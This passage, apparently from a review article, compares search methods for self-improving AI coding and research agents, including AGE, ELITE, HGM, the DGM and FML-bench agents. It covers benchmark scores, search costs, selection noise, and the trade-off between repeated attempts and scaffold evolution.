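*Beneath the Surface*, the study with the four-parent pools, offers a cleaner comparison. Wang and colleagues ran four existing methods for 20 generations each on banking and coding tasks, using two scaffolds. They then revised the greedy method, A-Evolve, to make a fifth, Audit-Guided Evolution (AGE). The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded over eight runs of the whole benchmark, with the search cost in brackets.

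| Method | Next parent | Banking, MiniSWE | Banking, Codex | Coding, MiniSWE | Coding, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 27.4% | 30.3% | 65.9% | 69.9% |
| AHE | Newest version | 32.9% ($1,235) | 36.2% ($1,385) | 70.2% ($853) | 72.1% ($1,066) |
| HyperAgents | Sampled from archive | 32.6% ($867) | 36.9% ($1,176) | 67.7% ($723) | 72.6% ($987) |
| GEPA | Sampled from Pareto archive | 28.2% ($2,263) | 29.5% ($2,373) | 68.5% ($1,629) | 68.1% ($1,939) |
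| A-Evolve | Top scorer | 26.3% ($1,058) | 28.1% ($1,524) | 68.0% ($984) | 68.0% ($1,254) |
| AGE | Top scorer | 34.0% ($1,071) | 38.1% ($1,481) | 71.8% ($983) | 73.5% ($1,161) |

A-Evolve and AGE both always edit the top-scoring agent, but A-Evolve finished below the starting agent in three of the four settings, while AGE had the best score in all four. AGE beat A-Evolve by an average of 6.8 points at about the same cost.

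AGE differs mainly in how it plans an edit. A language model first reads the parent's tool calls and their results, without seeing the benchmark scores, and separates what it observed from what it infers. The editing agent must then name the behaviour to change, the likely cause, the replacement and the expected trade-off. It makes one coherent change and checks the code that depends on it.

AGE also changes how A-Evolve selects and accepts agents when scores tie. Among equal top scorers, it picks the one that does worse than the starting agent on the fewest tasks. A-Evolve accepts a child only if it beats its parent, while AGE also accepts a child with the same score if it is cheaper to run. Ties are common because each version attempts only 19 or 20 validation tasks once, so these changes could matter. A-Evolve's final agents came from generations 1, 1, 4 and 2, so its searches found nothing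 better in the remaining 16 to 19 generations. A lucky early score could have caused this by blocking later children, and AGE's acceptance rule would block slightly fewer of them.

AGE beat HyperAgents by 1.4, 1.2, 4.1 and 0.9 points, and its searches cost 18% to 36% more. Only the 4.1-point lead clearly exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same agents. Wang and colleagues report one search per method in each setting, and they designed AGE after studying the other methods' results on these benchmarks. The results are therefore weak evidence that greedy selection beats an archive, but they show that a greedy search with good edits can do as well as one that keeps an archive.

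The latest-only rule also did well. Averaged over the four settings, AHE scored 52.9% and HyperAgents 52.5%. AHE's editing agent considers whether to keep, revise or undo the previous change, so it can repair a bad edit without returning to an older version. The latest-only search in the DGM study did not include this step. A separate coding agent wrote AGE's edits, so a parent's own editing skill did not matter.

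### Choosing edits without running any tasks

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, went further and removed scores from the search altogether. Their team includes several of HGM's designers. Each generation of their system, ELITE, works as follows:

1. The language model reads the current version's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific limitation.
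2. The system implements each proposal separately, starting from the current version every time.
3. Scripts discard any child that does not compile or lacks a required interface.
4. The model compares the remaining children, picks ideas that work together and writes them into a fresh copy of the current version.
5. The combined version becomes the new parent if it passes stricter checks, including a short test of its tool calls and main loop. Otherwise the current version stays.

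This method follows the latest-only rule but puts much more work into each edit. The comparison with the DGM and HGM used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with three searches per method. The DGM and HGM used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches. No search used the other two benchmarks, which had 50 tasks each.

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task evaluations | Tokens | API cost |
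|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 2.9 billion | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 2.1 billion | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 80 million | $8 |

ELITE came within three points of HGM on SWE-bench Pro at about a quarter of the cost. Unlike the DGM's and HGM's, its Pro score is free of selection luck, because ELITE never used those tasks to choose anything. On both other benchmarks, every ELITE run beat every DGM and HGM run. If all nine searches were equally good, this would happen by chance on a given benchmark about once in 84 tries. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE trailed further on Pro (45.6%, against 50.0% for the DGM and 48.3% for HGM) but again had the best scores on the other two benchmarks.

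Ren and colleagues did not match the compute budgets, and they do not report how good the DGM's and HGM's agents were after the first $8. That matters because most of the gain on Pro came immediately. When they later tested the seven children from the first successful generation of one run, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, up from 60.0%. Almost any working edit seems to have fixed the starting agent's main weakness. Even a version of ELITE that made only one edit per generation, and so had no alternatives to select from, reached 81.7%. Results on a benchmark with such easy early gains are weak evidence about how to choose parents.

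Ren and colleagues found that removing the checks on working code hurt ELITE more than removing anything else they tested. Without the checks, ELITE averaged 59.4% on Pro, slightly below the starting agent. One of the first seven children scored only 3.3%, so a single bad edit can wipe out nearly all of an agent's ability.

Another variant, a kind of greedy search, tested all seven children in each generation on 30 Pro tasks and continued from the best. It scored 91.7% on Pro, the highest of any method, but its scores of 70.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot were both below ELITE's. These results come from a single search, which could use up to 2,100 evaluations over ten generations (210 per generation), far more than HGM.

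The study also compares the DGM and HGM over repeated runs. HGM's average score was about two points higher on each of the three benchmarks, and it cost a third less. But the two methods' scores overlapped across runs on all three, so the difference in scores may be luck.

ELITE also improved a stronger starting agent, Claude Opus 5.5 with the hand-built mini-swe-agent scaffold. The agent's score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on Pro, from 70% to 78% on SWE-bench Verified and from 72% to 78% on Polyglot.

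### Greedy, tree and evolutionary search in research agents

Agents that do machine-learning research face a similar choice of what to build on next. They edit training code instead of themselves, so experiments on them test the search policy separately from any change in editing skill. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six such agents the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor. They allowed each agent 100 steps on each of 18 research tasks, repeated every search three times, and also built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch. Below, an improvement of 0.1 means a tenth of the distance between the worst and best possible scores.

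| Agent | Search policy | Mean improvement on held-out tests | Tokens per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy, then several branches | 0.208 | not given |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search | 0.193 | 1.43 million |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 | 1.74 million |
| AIDE | Improves the best program and repairs broken ones | 0.178 | 1.74 million |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary, with several populations | 0.151 | 0.93 million |
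| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 1.08 million |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains of edits | 0.132 | 2.29 million |

The greedy agent tied with the best tree search. Its average was higher than that of OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search, but about three-quarters of the gap came from one privacy task, where the greedy agent improved the score by 0.575 and OpenEvolve by 0.032. OpenEvolve did better on 10 of the 18 tasks.

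Zou and colleagues attribute the mixed results to differences in how often small edits help. When they divided the tasks by how common improvements were, the greedy agent ranked first where they were common and sixth where they were rare. Based on this idea, AdaptiveSearch starts greedily and permanently switches to developing several of its best programs in parallel once the score has stopped rising for a set number of steps. It ranked in the top two on both groups of tasks. The researchers designed it after seeing the results on the same 18 tasks, and its lead of 0.015 is small, but its performance is consistent with the earlier calculation that an archive becomes more useful once the best program stops improving.

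Exploring more widely did not help by itself. The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried had almost no correlation with its final improvement (0.01). How early the agent improved on the baseline was a better predictor.

Earlier work on these agents also found that edits mattered more than search policy. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), Toledo and colleagues (2025) gained little by replacing AIDE's search with Monte Carlo tree search and evolutionary search while keeping its edit types, and concluded that the edits were the bottleneck. They also found that programs did worse on the final test than in validation, a gap that can mislead a search. *AIRA_2* (2026) attributes this gap partly to using the same validation data to guide a search and to select its final program. It adds that when each test takes hours, a search that runs tests one at a time can't explore enough to benefit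 from a sophisticated policy.

### Random sampling as a rival to evolution

If the search policy matters so little, a search may not need one. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested two simple alternatives in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. The first samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The second also shows the model earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran, regardless of score.

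One experiment compared two ways of searching for scaffolds that help a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, answer competition mathematics questions. Independent sampling tested 50 scaffolds, and ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system, tested about 60. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the winners ten times, a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat a run of the randomly sampled one 49% of the time, so the two performed about equally well.

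Both lost to a simple hand-designed scaffold that asks the model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. The searches had picked their winners from noisy scores, and the winners' accuracy fell by more than 10 points between validation and the final test. Retesting the best fifth of the random scaffolds before choosing a winner fixed much of the problem, and the new choice did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. In this case, using more compute to measure the candidates helped more than evolving them.

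Results were similar on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second method did so on six, though ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. On one problem, the earlier search had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote that problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the earlier one.

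In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two, while building on randomly chosen earlier programs beat AIDE in six. Building on earlier programs clearly helped in these competitions, but choosing the best-scoring ones did not. Choosing parents at random also worked surprisingly well in HyperAgents.

These experiments mostly concern programs that a model can write in a single response. A full coding agent is much larger, and a sequence of edits can build features that no single response would contain. Random sampling from scratch is therefore a weaker baseline for the DGM or HGM. However, a search that picks parents at random would be an easy control to run.

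### Repeated attempts at each task

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to solve more tasks with a fixed model, improving the scaffold and trying each task again. The experiments ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and every method had five attempts per task. The scaffold search, AHE, used its attempts on five successive versions of the scaffold, running each version once on every task.

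The table shows averages over the three models. In the first column, the agents never saw the benchmark's tests and had to judge their own work. In the second, they saw the test results, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Use of the five attempts | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt with the starting scaffold) | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
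| Each attempt revises the previous one | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Improve one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Improve a separate scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The shared scaffold did worst in both columns among the methods that used all five attempts. With tests, its success rate on a single attempt was 69.7%, only about two points above the starting scaffold's. Most of the rise to 79.0% came from having five attempts.

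Wang and colleagues also split the benchmark, using 45 tasks to improve the scaffold, 10 to choose a version and 34 for the final score. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the search, though with only 34 final tasks, they could have missed a gain of a few points.

This is evidence against a short latest-only search like AHE's five rounds. It doesn't show that longer searches such as HGM's would also fail, and HGM's large run gained 5.3 points on unseen tasks. The second column also favours repeated attempts more than most real work would. A user who has reliable tests can run an agent until it passes them. Without tests, the agent has to recognise its best attempt, and in that case five independent attempts gained only about four points.

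Scaffold changes did much better in long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent must discover, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it kept the same scaffold and 77.5 when it could rewrite its scaffold during each game. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Agents had 2,000 actions per game in both conditions. They wrote tools for comparing successive screens and keeping track of routes, which remained useful for the rest of the game. On five strategy and simulation games, with 12 hours for each, scores rose less, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. In all these games, the agent modified its current scaffold as it played and did not choose among stored versions.

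### What the finished agent costs to run

Repeated attempts use extra compute on every new task, while a search uses compute once to find an agent that may be better from then on. Suppose a user would otherwise make five attempts per task, and a search finds an agent that does as well in one, with the same compute per attempt. Each task then saves four runs. Ignoring the compute used to write edits, a search with 800 task evaluations breaks even after 200 tasks, and HGM's 8,000-evaluation search after 2,000. If the improvement doesn't carry over to new tasks, as in the split experiment on Terminal-Bench, the search never breaks even.

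The new agent may also cost more per run. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang and colleagues found that eight of the eleven evolved agents that had become more reliable also cost more per attempt than the starting agent. (This count covers the four existing methods.) Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the cost of each success:

| | Banking, MiniSWE | Banking, Codex | Coding, MiniSWE | Coding, Codex |
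|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | $2.83 | $3.26 | $1.18 | $1.27 |
| HyperAgents | $2.53 | $2.98 | $0.98 | $1.53 |
| AGE | $2.24 | $2.92 | $0.91 | $1.16 |

Most of the evolved agents cost less per success than the agents they started from, even when each attempt cost more. The exception is HyperAgents' coding agent with the Codex scaffold, which raised the success rate from 69.9% to 72.6% but cost 21% more per success. AGE's search in that setting cost $173 more than HyperAgents', but the agent it produced cost 26 cents less per attempt, so the savings would cover the extra search cost after about 660 attempts.

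With the MiniSWE scaffold on coding tasks, AGE saved about 27 cents per success compared with the starting agent, so it would take roughly 3,600 successes to recover the full $983 cost of its search.

An evolved agent can also reduce the total cost of repeated attempts by needing fewer of them. On the banking tasks with MiniSWE, the starting agent solved 54.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, for $6.20 per task. AHE's agent solved 56.7% in four attempts for about $3.55 per task, although each attempt cost more.
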